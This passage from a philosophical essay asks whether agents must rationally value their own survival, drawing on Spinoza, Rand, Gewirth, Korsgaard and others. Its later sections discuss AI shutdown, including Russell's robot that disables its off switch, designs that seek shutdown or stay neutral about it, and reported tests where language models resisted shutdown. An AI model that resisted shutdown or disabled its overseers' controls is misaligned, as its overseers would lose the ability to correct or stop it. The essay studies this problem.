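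The two agents also value different things. The first wants whatever its goal is about, such as paperclips, while the second wants its goals satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. Neither value follows from the other or from the principle that one should take the means to one's ends, so the choice between the sums is an assumption.

An agent may not need a separate postulate about which sum to use, but only because its terminal values already include an answer, which can differ from one value to another. If Marian wants the wall to be blue for its own sake, she seems already to want it to be blue tomorrow, whether or not she will care by then. The first sum only spells out what she values. Not every desire is like this. Parfit pointed out that a person may want to swim when the moon rises only if he still wants to then. If he loses that desire before then, nothing has gone wrong by his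 present standard.

Suppose that before the fire somebody offers Ann a pill that would make her as indifferent to her own existence as Ben is. If she wants to exist even if she later stops caring about it, she should refuse the pill, because after taking it she might stay in her chair and lose something she now values at 10. If she wants to exist only for as long as she cares about existing, that wish gives her no reason to refuse.

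## Arguments that every rational agent must value its own existence

Ann's pill would make her like Ben, who gives no weight to his own existence when he makes choices. Some philosophers think that valuing one's own existence is part of being an agent, or at least part of valuing anything. If they are right, an agent needs neither a bridge premise nor any particular goal to conclude that it should preserve itself.

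This could mean that Ben is impossible, because nothing indifferent to its own existence could act. Or it could mean that Ben is possible but inconsistent, because the things he does value commit him to valuing his existence too.

The first version has trouble showing that agents ought to value their existence. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, discusses a similar problem with the principle that people should pursue their own greatest satisfaction. Some people defend that principle by claiming that everyone really wants whatever will make them happiest. On that view, a heroin addict is making a mistake, like someone who drinks white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. Korsgaard answers that nobody could then knowingly break the principle, so it would describe what people do and couldn't tell them what they ought to do. In the same way, there is no point in telling agents that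 they ought to value their existence if they can't fail to.

### Spinoza on striving to persist

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that everything strives to continue existing, including stones. The argument comes in Propositions 4 to 6 of the third part:

1. Only an external cause can destroy a thing.
2. So nothing contains anything that could destroy it.
3. Every particular thing expresses, in a limited way, the power by which God exists and acts.
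4. So everything strives, as far as it can by its own power, to continue existing.

Most recent commentators think Spinoza's argument depends mainly on its first line, that only an external cause can destroy a thing. Spinoza finds this self-evident, because the definition of a thing states what it is for that thing to exist, and so can't include anything that would end its existence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) points out that a lit candle burns itself up and a time bomb blows itself apart. Spinoza could reply that candles and bombs aren't genuine single things or, as Don Garrett suggests, that some apparent self-destruction has external causes. Spinoza explains suicide this way, as the effect of outside forces that have overcome the person's nature. This reply protects the first line but makes it hard to test, since we can call whatever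 destroys a thing external to it.

Even if nothing destroys itself, it doesn't follow that everything tries to survive. Lin's *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire* traces this objection to Leibniz. A thing might last forever if left alone, yet offer no resistance to outside forces that destroy it. Or it might be active, but only in ways that don't affect its survival. Ben's case is consistent with the premise that nothing destroys itself, because he does nothing to harm himself. He just doesn't resist the fire, an external cause that he didn't start.

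Lin thinks the third line can fill the gap. Many seventeenth-century philosophers believed that a cause passes on some of its nature to its effects. If God's power keeps God in existence, and all other things have a share of that power, then each of them has some power to keep itself in existence. This makes the argument much stronger, but only for someone who accepts Spinoza's view that everything is a way in which a single substance, God, exists.

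It is also unclear how a principle about stones applies to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Spinoza's wording resembles a law of inertia, that things stay as they are unless something disturbs them. Yet he thinks people strive to know more and to live more powerfully, which means changing. He also describes men obsessed with money or esteem who don't seem to be pursuing survival at all. The encyclopedia concludes that, for Spinoza, people consciously seek to preserve themselves most of the time, and fail to when their ideas are confused. It can therefore still make sense to say that people ought to preserve themselves, because a confused person can do better. But on this account Ben would have to be confused about something, and his beliefs about the fire and his own worth are true.

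Spinoza would have rejected the argument from "I am valuable" to "I ought to preserve myself". He held that we judge things good because we strive for them, not the other way around. So an agent's belief in its own worth would result from its striving to survive and couldn't be the reason for it.

### Rand's indestructible robot

Ayn Rand made a similar claim about living things only. Her argument, which Moen reconstructs in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, goes roughly like this:

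1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
2. Only a being with something to lose can act to gain or keep anything.
3. What a being fundamentally has to lose is its life.
4. So only beings that face life or death can have values.
5. So each being's own life is its ultimate value, and other things are valuable to it only as far as they support its life.

To get an ought from this, Rand also needs the premise that everyone should do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself. In his *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Michael Huemer lists this as one of her unstated premises. He also thinks that Rand begs the question by assuming that value is always value for someone. Moore, for example, rejected that assumption, because he believed that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody benefited from it.

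#### What the robot has to lose

Rand defended the second and third lines by imagining a robot that moves and acts but can't be damaged or changed. She thought it could have no values, because nothing could be good or bad for it. In "On the Randian Argument" (1971), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked why the robot couldn't read her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and adopt the values it recommends.

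Harry Binswanger, a philosopher who supports Rand's views, replied in a 1977 letter published on the blog Check Your Premises. He pointed out that one of the arguments the robot would find convincing is that it can't have any values. He then imagined the robot gathering stones into piles and leaving footprints. Since neither the piles nor the footprints make any difference to the robot, he saw no basis for calling the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect.

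But we can tell them apart. If someone scattered the stones, the robot might gather them again, while if someone swept away the footprints, it might just carry on. That difference would be evidence of a goal, though Binswanger could still say the goal doesn't matter to the robot.

Moen agrees that something has to matter to the robot, but denies that this depends on whether it can die. He imagines one robot that could be destroyed but feels nothing, and another that is indestructible but has human emotions. The first has no reason to avoid destruction, because it wouldn't care. The second has a reason not to burn down its house, because losing the house would make it miserable. He also describes a patient who can buy an anaesthetic for $5 before an operation that will go equally well without it. She has an excellent reason to buy it, although it won't affect her survival.

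One might object that feelings exist to keep living things alive, so an indestructible robot couldn't have any. Moen answers that the robot's feelings would then have no purpose, but that this doesn't make them impossible.

#### From a condition to an ultimate value

Even if only beings that can die have values, the fifth line doesn't follow, and the argument depends mostly on that line. Nozick objected that a necessary condition of something valuable need not be valuable itself. Being cured of cancer is valuable and requires having cancer, but having cancer is not valuable.

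According to Check Your Premises, his article started a long exchange, and the philosophers Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen replied in 1978. They later defended their position in *In Defense of Natural End Ethics* (1983), describing it as a "natural end" interpretation of Rand. In *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Rasmussen calls it a life-based approach to natural teleology, where teleology means explaining a thing by the end it serves. On this view, a living thing needs life in order to have values, and life is also what its activities are for. That would make cancer a poor comparison, because a cure isn't for the sake of the disease.

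Moen doubts that biology can support such a strong conclusion. Our hearts and lungs may work to keep us alive, but the right thing to do isn't always what our bodies prompt us to do. If our deliberate actions also aimed at life automatically, we wouldn't need an ethical principle that we should aim at it.

Rand herself seems to have held that ethics begins with a choice to live, and that nobody has to make this choice. Binswanger confirms this reading in his letter, writing that all the oughts in her ethics depend on the choice and that one can't say a person ought to choose to live. If so, her argument gives Ben no reason to leave the building unless he has already chosen to live.

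Nathaniel Branden, an associate of Rand's, tried to show that Ben has made the choice without realizing it. He argued that anyone who acts values acting, which is part of living, and so contradicts himself if he doesn't hold life as his standard. Moen grants that anyone who acts values his life to some extent. But a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is ultimately valuable, can value his life a great deal as the source of his pleasures and still rank pleasure above it without contradicting himself.

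Binswanger considers the related objection that a person who has done enough to stay alive can spend her spare time on something else. He answers that there is no spare time, since everything she does either helps her to survive or uses up energy that could have helped. That may be true, but it doesn't show that she should judge everything by its effect on her survival. Everything she does also affects how much money she spends, but she needn't judge everything by that.

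#### Moen's two claims

Rand didn't think just any way of staying alive was good enough. In Cato Unbound's *Biology and Interests* (2010), the philosopher Roderick Long finds two strands in her work. In one, a certain way of living is the means to the goal of survival, while in the other, that way of living is itself the goal. The difference matters for Nozick's question of why someone shouldn't live as a parasite on other people, which some could do for their whole lives. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015) replies that parasites depend on deceiving their hosts, which makes their way of life self-destructive. But if some of them get away with it, only the second strand gives a reason against living that way. Moen thinks Rand isn't entitled to the second strand, because if all value comes from life, she has no further value by which to call one life more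 proper than another.

Moen's own solution is to divide "life is the ultimate value" into two claims. The first is that life is the ultimate *purpose* of valuing things, which he thinks is false because that purpose is happiness. The second is that life is the *standard* by which we should choose our actions, which he thinks may be true. People who do whatever pleases them are guided by the values they already have, which may be bad. They might end up happier if they asked instead what would support their lives, but whether they would is a question for psychology.

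On this view, choosing to live is rational if and only if a person has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. Moen imagines a patient with two good years left. A medicine would give her two or three more months, but it would cost 75 per cent of her salary and leave her constantly nauseated. He thinks she should refuse it if the poverty and nausea are bad enough.

Unlike Rand's view, Moen's can give Ben a reason to leave even if he has not chosen to live, because he may still have happy years ahead of him. But this is a reason to survive for the sake of happiness, so a robot that felt nothing would not have it, even if it could easily be destroyed.

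### Life as the origin of value

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, connected value with survival through metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Philosophers and cognitive scientists known as *enactivists*, including Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, have developed his idea. The argument is roughly this:

1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself from materials around it.
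2. It can fail to do this, and then it dies.
3. So its surroundings can be better or worse for it, depending on whether they help it to continue.
4. So value enters the world with living things that have to maintain themselves.

A common example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. The coffee robot is different because it can sit in a cupboard for a year without its battery and then start again.

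The argument depends mainly on the third line, and Ezequiel Di Paolo, himself an enactivist, argued in 2005 that this line needs a further condition. A cell that merely keeps rebuilding itself either succeeds or fails, so two environments in which it succeeds are equally good for it. For one to be better than the other, the cell has to respond to signs that it is nearing its limits by changing what it does. A bacterium that moves away when the sugar runs low meets this condition.

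The argument may explain how anything came to be good or bad for anyone, but the origin of value doesn't have to be its purpose. A city may exist because of a river crossing, and its citizens can still build a theatre that has nothing to do with the crossing. Enactivists can accept this, since many think habits and social life create new norms beyond those of metabolism. Ben's body has been maintaining itself for years, and the fire is certainly bad for it, but the argument doesn't explain why Ben, who can reflect on what his body is doing, should make self-maintenance his own aim.

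### Gewirth on the necessary goods of action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth began with action and made no assumptions about biology. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he asked what agents must accept from their own point of view if they do anything for a purpose:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, by whatever standard led me to pursue it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act successfully for any purpose at all.
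4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

Well-being here includes life, health and whatever else a person generally needs to act. Gewirth then argued that each agent must claim a right to these goods and grant the same right to every other agent. Most of his critics have attacked that later step, but the argument for self-preservation needs only the first four lines.

The argument depends mainly on its third line, because that line covers every purpose. The obvious counterexample is an agent whose only purpose is to end its own agency, since it doesn't seem to need continued life for anything. Gewirth's defenders can reply that this agent still needs freedom and well-being until it achieves its purpose, because it would fail if someone locked it up or knocked it out.

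This reply succeeds, but the argument then proves only that the agent must value being alive for as long as its purpose requires. Ben is in a similar position to an agent whose purpose no longer requires it to be alive, because his death would defeat none of his purposes.

Gewirth could say that agents should value what they need for any purpose they might later have, as well as for their current ones. This is partly right, since people in despair often have no purposes beyond their present misery, and many of them later have plenty. But a person who protects the means to his future purposes must already care whether those purposes succeed, and acting for some purpose today doesn't commit him to caring about that.

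### Korsgaard on valuing one's humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard looked for something that an agent must value in order to have any reasons at all. She started from the fact that people can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them:

1. To act on an impulse, I have to treat it as a reason.
2. I can treat it as a reason only in the light of some conception of myself that I value, such as being a friend or a teacher.
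3. I need such conceptions because I am a reflective being who can't act without reasons, and this is my reason for keeping to any of them.
4. So if I value anything, I must value myself as a being of this kind.

She uses *humanity* to mean being of this kind. Someone could stop thinking of herself as a teacher, but she couldn't give up her humanity and still have reasons for what she does.

The argument depends mainly on its third line. Critics object that the source of a value doesn't have to be valuable itself, just as a referee's decision can turn a shot into a goal without the referee being a goal. Korsgaard can answer that if Ben treats his wish to sit down as a reason for sitting down, he gives his own capacity for choice a kind of authority, and he would be inconsistent if he then regarded that capacity as worthless. On this reading, she isn't claiming that value passes from the things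 we choose back to the chooser.

If this is right, Ben must value his humanity. He could easily agree, because he already believes that he is valuable. But treating something as an authority differs from wanting it to last. A man who accepts a court's judgment as binding can be content for the court to close next year. If valuing one's humanity means respecting it, as Kant thought, we still need an argument that respecting something involves prolonging it. Korsgaard's argument could show that Ben would be wrong to treat himself with contempt, but staying in his chair isn't obviously contemptuous.

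### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith's argument comes closer to what self-preservation requires, because it mentions the future. In *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013), he started from the idea that we can judge an agent by how well it does what agents do, much as we judge a toaster by how well it makes toast. The part that bears on survival goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has capacities for finding out what the world is like and for getting what it wants.
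2. An ideal agent has these capacities to the full and uses them perfectly.
3. An ideal agent must therefore desire that its capacities be available for use, now and in the future, and that its other desires not interfere with them.
4. An agent has reason to do what its ideal counterpart would want.
5. So every agent has a reason to keep its rational capacities in existence.

Smith supports the third line with cases in which desires get in the way of knowledge. A man who badly wants to believe his business is doing well may avoid checking the accounts. An ideal agent would check them, and Smith thinks something in its desires must explain why. He also points out that reasoning takes time. Someone who works through a long proof relies on her later self to finish it, and on her earlier self to have done the first half properly.

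If the argument works, Ben has a reason to leave even though he has no wish to survive. But it doesn't give him any special responsibility for himself. Smith argues that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to care only about its own capacities, so Ben has the same kind of reason to help Ann get out. If he could save the capacities of five other people only by staying behind, the argument might imply that he should stay.

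Michael Bukoski, in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016), argued that Smith had not shown that an ideal agent must have these desires. The third line is hard to defend, because an agent can use a capacity perfectly without wanting to have it, just as a healthy person digests her lunch without wanting to digest it. If an ideal agent is never tempted to ignore the accounts, it doesn't need a further desire to resist the temptation.

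Smith can reply that without such a desire, the agent would be lucky that its other desires never led it astray, and that an ideal agent should be reliable whatever else it wants. But a settled disposition to follow the evidence, which need not be a desire, could also make the agent reliable.

The desire for future capacities is even harder to justify. A watch that keeps perfect time for nine years and then stops was not a worse watch in its ninth year. Similarly, Ben might reason perfectly until the fire reaches him. The woman with the long proof has a reason to stay alive until she finishes it, but that is because she wants to finish it. To show that Ben falls short of the ideal, Smith would have to treat lasting longer as part of being a better agent, which is close to what he set out to prove.

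### Whether a condition of valuing is itself valuable

Except for Spinoza's, all of these arguments say that an agent's existence makes something else possible, such as having values or acting for a purpose. It is tempting to move directly from "survival is necessary for valuing" to "survival is valuable". But the necessity holds at each moment separately:

V(t) → E(t)

An agent has to exist at a given time to value anything at that time, but this alone doesn't give it a reason to preserve itself. If Ben values his chair now, he has to exist now, which he already does, so he doesn't need to do anything. He has to exist tomorrow to value anything tomorrow, but valuing his chair now doesn't commit him to valuing anything later. He has a reason to survive the night only if he cares about valuing things tomorrow, or about something else that he can't have if he dies.

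Each argument therefore needs a further assumption to reach the future:

| Argument | What depends on existing | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rand | Having values | Values are ultimately for the sake of life |
| Jonas | Things being good or bad for a living being | The being should adopt its body's aim as its own |
| Gewirth | Acting for a purpose | The agent has purposes that its death would defeat |
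| Korsgaard | Having the capacity to choose for reasons | Valuing the capacity involves prolonging it |
| Smith | Using one's rational capacities later | An ideal agent wants to have them later |

Gewirth's assumption is true of most people, but it makes his argument one about survival as a means to other goals. The other assumptions would give an agent a reason to survive regardless of its goals, but these are the claims Ben would dispute, and he can do so without giving up anything he values.

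### Agents and shmagents

Even if one of these arguments showed that agents must value their own continued existence, it would face a problem that the philosopher David Enoch raised for all such arguments in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagined a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever a constitutivist considers essential to agency. If valuing one's existence is essential, Ben can admit that he is a shmagent and still compare his options and pick the comfortable chair over the hard one. The argument would also have to show why he should care about being an agent.

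A constitutivist could try to give Ben a reason to be an agent, but that reason couldn't come from what agency involves, since Ben wants to know why he should be an agent at all. Like Pigden, Enoch compares this to chess, where a player has no reason to checkmate his opponent unless he has a reason to play.

The usual reply is that nobody can step outside agency the way they can step outside a game. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that anyone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do. Velleman has similarly replied that a question about reasons makes sense only from within agency, so a real "shmagent", who stands outside agency, couldn't ask it.

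Enoch answered in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it authority. Even if a man couldn't stop playing chess, he could doubt that he had any reason to win. Constitutivists find this less convincing for agency than for chess, because the man who doubts whether he should win relies on standards from outside the game, and they don't think there are any standards for choice outside agency.

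Their reply may work for some norms. If Ben can't deliberate at all without trying to be consistent, it is hard to see how he could deliberate about whether to be consistent. But he can deliberate about whether to go on existing, and he can stop being an agent by dying. Ferrero accepts that people can use their agency to end it. A parliament voting on whether to dissolve itself has to follow its own rules of procedure, but those rules don't require it to vote against dissolution.

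## Whether a wish to survive has to be built in

Ben can deliberate without wanting to survive, but hardly anyone is like him. Most people care about their own existence before they have heard any argument for doing so. If that wish doesn't come from reason, its most likely source in living things is natural selection.

### Who is left after fifty rounds

Suppose a population contains 1,000 agents that protect themselves and 1,000 that don't. Every round brings some danger, such as a fire. The agents that protect themselves have a 0.99 chance of surviving each round, and the others have a 0.90 chance. Their chances of surviving 50 rounds are

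0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

0.90^50 ≈ 0.005

On average, about 605 of the agents that protect themselves remain, and about 5 of those that don't. The share of agents that protect themselves has risen from half to more than 99 per cent, although no agent has changed its mind.

This explains why the wish to survive is so common, but it doesn't show that agents without it are irrational. If hawks eat most of the white mice in a dark field, nearly all the remaining mice will be dark, but the white ones made no mistake in reasoning. Similarly, a crowd of Bens would shrink quickly, though each would have consistent preferences until he died.

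In *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, Felis makes the same point about fairness. Many social animals react badly to unfair treatment, so selection may well have given us our belief that fairness is good, but that doesn't show that fairness is good. Felis still thinks that evolution can support a theory of value. He argues that whatever benefits an organism's fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants, is valuable to it. On this theory, survival could be valuable to Ben whether he wants it or not. But an organism can reproduce successfully without surviving for long afterward, as Pacific salmon do when they die soon after spawning. Felis also extends the theory to an organism's relatives and eventually to all human beings. That gives Ben more reason to live if he can help them, and more reason to give up his life if his death would help them more.

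Selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. A woman who wants to exist and a woman who stays alive only to look after her children will both leave a burning building. They may behave differently once the children have grown up, because the second woman no longer has that reason to protect herself. A direct aversion to danger also works in animals that can't plan. A mouse can't work out that a cat would put an end to its search for food, but it can be afraid of cats. This may be why animals evolved such fears instead of relying on reasoning about why they need to stay alive.

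### Survival as the only basic goal

Some writers give survival a larger role. Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, derived expected-utility behaviour from the goal of maximising the chance of survival. A simple version of the idea begins with the chance of surviving a gamble:

P(survival) = Σ P(survival | outcome) × P(outcome)

This is the formula for expected utility, with the chance of surviving each outcome in place of its utility. Suppose an animal has a 0.2 chance of surviving the night with no food, 0.8 with one meal and 0.9 with two. A guaranteed meal gives it a 0.8 chance, while a coin toss between no meals and two gives it only 0.55, so it should take the meal. If one meal would give it only a 0.3 chance, it should take the coin toss. An animal that cares only about survival can therefore be cautious or reckless about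 food and still have consistent preferences.

An agent can have consistent preferences without maximising its chance of survival. Ann's preferences are consistent, but she doesn't maximise her chance of survival if she crosses a busy road to hear a concert. The derivation also starts from the premise that the agent wants to survive, so it can't give Ben a reason to want to survive.

The writer Jamie Freestone claims that self-perpetuation is the only basic goal. On this view, Omohundro and Bostrom are wrong to treat self-preservation as a means to other goals. A machine that makes paperclips will keep making them only if that helps it to last, because whatever fails to keep itself going disappears. Freestone admits that this is a tautology but thinks it is hard to deny.

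Everything that exists now, including Ben, has lasted until now. This is hard to deny because it says so little about what any particular agent wants. Freestone also mentions parasites so virulent that they kill their hosts and die with them, and worries that an AI could destroy humanity and then itself by pouring its resources into a doomed project. Such an AI would not last, but while it existed it would be pursuing a goal other than its own survival.

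### Selection by owners and designers

A scheduling program may last for years without doing anything to protect itself, because its owner finds it useful. So whether selection favours self-protection depends on what does the selecting. If in each round owners scrap 10 per cent of the robots that resist being turned off and 1 per cent of those that comply, the earlier result reverses. After 50 rounds, about 60 per cent of the compliant robots remain and about 0.5 per cent of the resisters.

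The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks thinks AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders can select for docility, and competition for the breeder's approval, however intense, won't make the dogs fierce. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers can foresee some of the effects of their changes, copy ideas from rival systems and redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without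 human supervision, selection would favour the ones best at staying alive.

Their reply is convincing as long as people can see which systems they are selecting. Owners could still favour resistance by accident. If robots that ignore interruptions finish more work, a company that keeps its most productive robots will keep those, even though it never wanted that trait.

### The debate between LeCun and Russell

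In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that machines have no survival instinct because they did not evolve. They wrote that intelligence helps an agent achieve goals but does not supply them. Natural selection gave animals both intelligence and a drive to survive, while an AI can use its intelligence for whatever goals people set.

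A public argument followed on Facebook, and the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it. Stuart Russell answered with a small decision problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person, which it can press without losing any reward. However small the risk of being switched off, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, though nobody has given the robot a survival instinct.

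LeCun replied that the robot's interest in surviving would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, which he compared to building cars without brakes. Zador objected that attacking people would be risky for a robot unless it was omnipotent, in which case it could protect its switch in other ways, such as with a force field. Russell pointed out that people also want to avoid having a robot that nobody can switch off.

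Russell's best point and LeCun's do not refute each other. Russell showed that a robot can have reason to protect itself without a built-in wish to survive, and LeCun accepted this when he said that the reason disappears once the robot finishes its errand. LeCun argued that designers can put other things in the objective that outweigh the robot's reason to protect itself. Russell doubted that they would get the objective right, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks after finding that clicks were the wrong target. Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, said the dispute was about whether people can reliably give machines the right values.

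Alex Turner, who proved a theorem about reward functions around the same time, criticised the article's logic in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*. He argued that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, a system that didn't evolve could still have one for another reason. He thought the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best way to pursue whatever objective a machine ends up with.

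LeCun also claimed that means to a goal motivate much more weakly than hardwired objectives. This may be true of animals, which often fail to do what their goals require, but it isn't true in general of agents that maximize expected utility. The brother's survival is worth 0.6 to him as a means to his sister's recovery. If he also had a hardwired terminal value of 0.1 for his own existence, his survival would matter six times as much to him as a means as it would for its own sake.

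The participants seem to have roughly kept their positions. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun expects future systems to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, and compares making them safe with making aeroplanes safe. Bengio has become more worried, and Futurism's *Drive to Survive* quotes him as telling *The Guardian* that leading AI models "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, says, much as Russell did, that an intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it needs to survive.

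### Adding, omitting or reversing the wish

A designer who can choose a robot's values could give it a terminal value for survival, leave that value out, reverse it, or try to make the robot neutral about survival. Suppose the robot can either serve one cup of coffee and let its owner turn it off now, or keep her from doing so and serve five cups before she turns it off tonight. Each cup is worth 1.

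| Design | Off now, one cup | Off tonight, five cups |
|---|---|---|
| Survival added, worth 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Survival omitted | 1 | 5 |
| Shutdown sought, worth 100 if it comes now | 101 | 5 |
| Neutral | Not ranked against tonight | Not ranked against now |

#### Added

Like Ann, the first robot is coherent because giving survival a finite weight breaks none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that some people may build such systems on purpose, for profit or because they want machines to replace humanity.

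Designers could also add a terminal value without meaning to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers agents that come to value the steps towards a goal for their own sake. This can happen even if the goal is shutdown. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for shutting down and 0.1 for each step towards its switch. If it can keep stepping back and approaching again, it gets more from eleven steps towards the switch than from shutting down, and it has to stay on to get any more.

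#### Omitted

The second robot is also coherent, but it still avoids the switch for the sake of the coffee. An agent with no terminal value on survival is indifferent to its own shutdown only if, as with Ben, nothing it cares about depends on its survival.

This is a problem for *Existential Indifference* (2026), which argues that a superintelligent AI can be safe only if it has no wish to persist. The paper claims that a model with the right attitude towards its own ending would not resist shutdown or favour itself over a replacement. That may be true if the attitude also governs how the model pursues its tasks, but removing only the wish to persist would leave the model with the second robot's reason to avoid the switch.

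#### Reversed

The third robot is like the shutdown-seeking agents that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two versions. In one, the AI's primary goal is shutdown and its secondary goal is useful work. In the other, shutdown is its only goal, and its owners promise to turn it off if it does the work reasonably well. A weak AI can't turn itself off, so it does the work, but one powerful enough to get past its restrictions turns itself off, which Conitzer thinks does no harm.

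Whether the first version is coherent depends on what "primary" means. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 and finishing the work is worth 1. If the AI can try only one of them, and has a 0.005 chance of succeeding at shutdown and a 0.9 chance of finishing the work, then trying to shut down has an expected value of 0.5 and working has an expected value of 0.9, so the AI does the work. If shutdown has absolute priority, the AI violates the continuity axiom, and it will pursue any chance of shutdown, however small, and never do the work.

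A coherent wish for shutdown can still be dangerous. Conitzer worries that an AI might destroy the world to shut itself down, or create other powerful AIs to make sure nobody turns it back on. It could also misbehave so badly that its owners feel they have to turn it off. And if shutdown is too easy, the AI is of little use, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) says of agents that, like AIXI with negative rewards, turn themselves off at the first opportunity.

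#### Neutral

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out three conditions from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The first and second robots fail the middle condition because they want to prevent shutdown, and the third robot fails it because it wants to cause shutdown.

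Thornley proved that it is hard to design an agent that won't interfere with its own shutdown button. He assumed, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares how it has treated the button only because of the consequences. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

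His own solution is an agent with no preference between shutting down earlier and later, though it still prefers more coffee to less when the time of shutdown is the same. This lack of preference must be a gap in the agent's preferences, which violates the completeness axiom, rather than ordinary indifference. Suppose the agent were indifferent between one cup with shutdown now and four cups with shutdown tonight, and also between that one cup and five cups with shutdown tonight. Transitivity would then make it indifferent between the four cups and the five, but it prefers five.

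If an agent is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Ben is indifferent between leaving the building and staying, so a comfortable chair worth 1 is enough to keep him there. A robot with a preferential gap between two options also has no preference between them, but it still has none after one of them improves slightly.

To see how this affects the switch, suppose that guarding it uses up a tenth of a cup's worth of effort but lowers the chance of early shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent:

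| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 5 |
| Guard the switch | 0.9 | 4.9 |

An ordinary robot compares average payoffs. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 and guarding it is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.5, so it guards the switch. The neutral robot compares the payoffs separately for early and late shutdown. Guarding yields less in both cases (0.9 rather than 1, and 4.9 rather than 5), so it leaves the switch alone.

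Many philosophers think rational preferences can have gaps, so the neutral robot isn't obviously incoherent. But it might trade two cups with early shutdown for four with late shutdown, and then trade those for one cup with early shutdown. Neither trade goes against its preferences, yet it ends up with one cup when it could have had two. The usual answer is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the robot has already passed up. The rule works, but the robot has to remember what it turned down. It also has to keep the gap in its preferences, because filling it would again give the robot a reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

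Thorstad argues that designs meant to solve the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", because they make agents worse at their work. For example, a robot that never gives anything up to stay on might not take a longer route around a hole in the floor, unless its designers treat breaking down differently from being turned off. Thorstad also doubts that an agent's unconditional preferences determine what it does when someone makes a request. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth, but drops it when he asks. A robot might similarly prefer to stay on unless its owner asks it to stop. Designers would still have to make sure the robot doesn't avoid being asked, as a dog might by hiding behind the sofa with its find.

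### Tests of language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the organisation Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. Thorstad reports these rates for the three most capable models:

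| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Allow shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | – | – | 2% |

The published accounts differ on how well the strongest wording worked, perhaps because Palisade ran several versions of the test. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, says that Grok 4 still resisted about 90 per cent of the time.

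The instructions may have been ambiguous, because the models had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. They may have thought the problems came first. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 with clearer instructions about how to comply, the three models they tested stopped resisting altogether. According to Thorstad, the models also did not resist when the researchers told them that the shutdown would wipe them out so that a more capable system could replace them. If the models had resisted because they wanted to survive, this warning should have given them more reason to resist. But Chin notes that Palisade's models resisted more when they learned that nobody would ever run them again.

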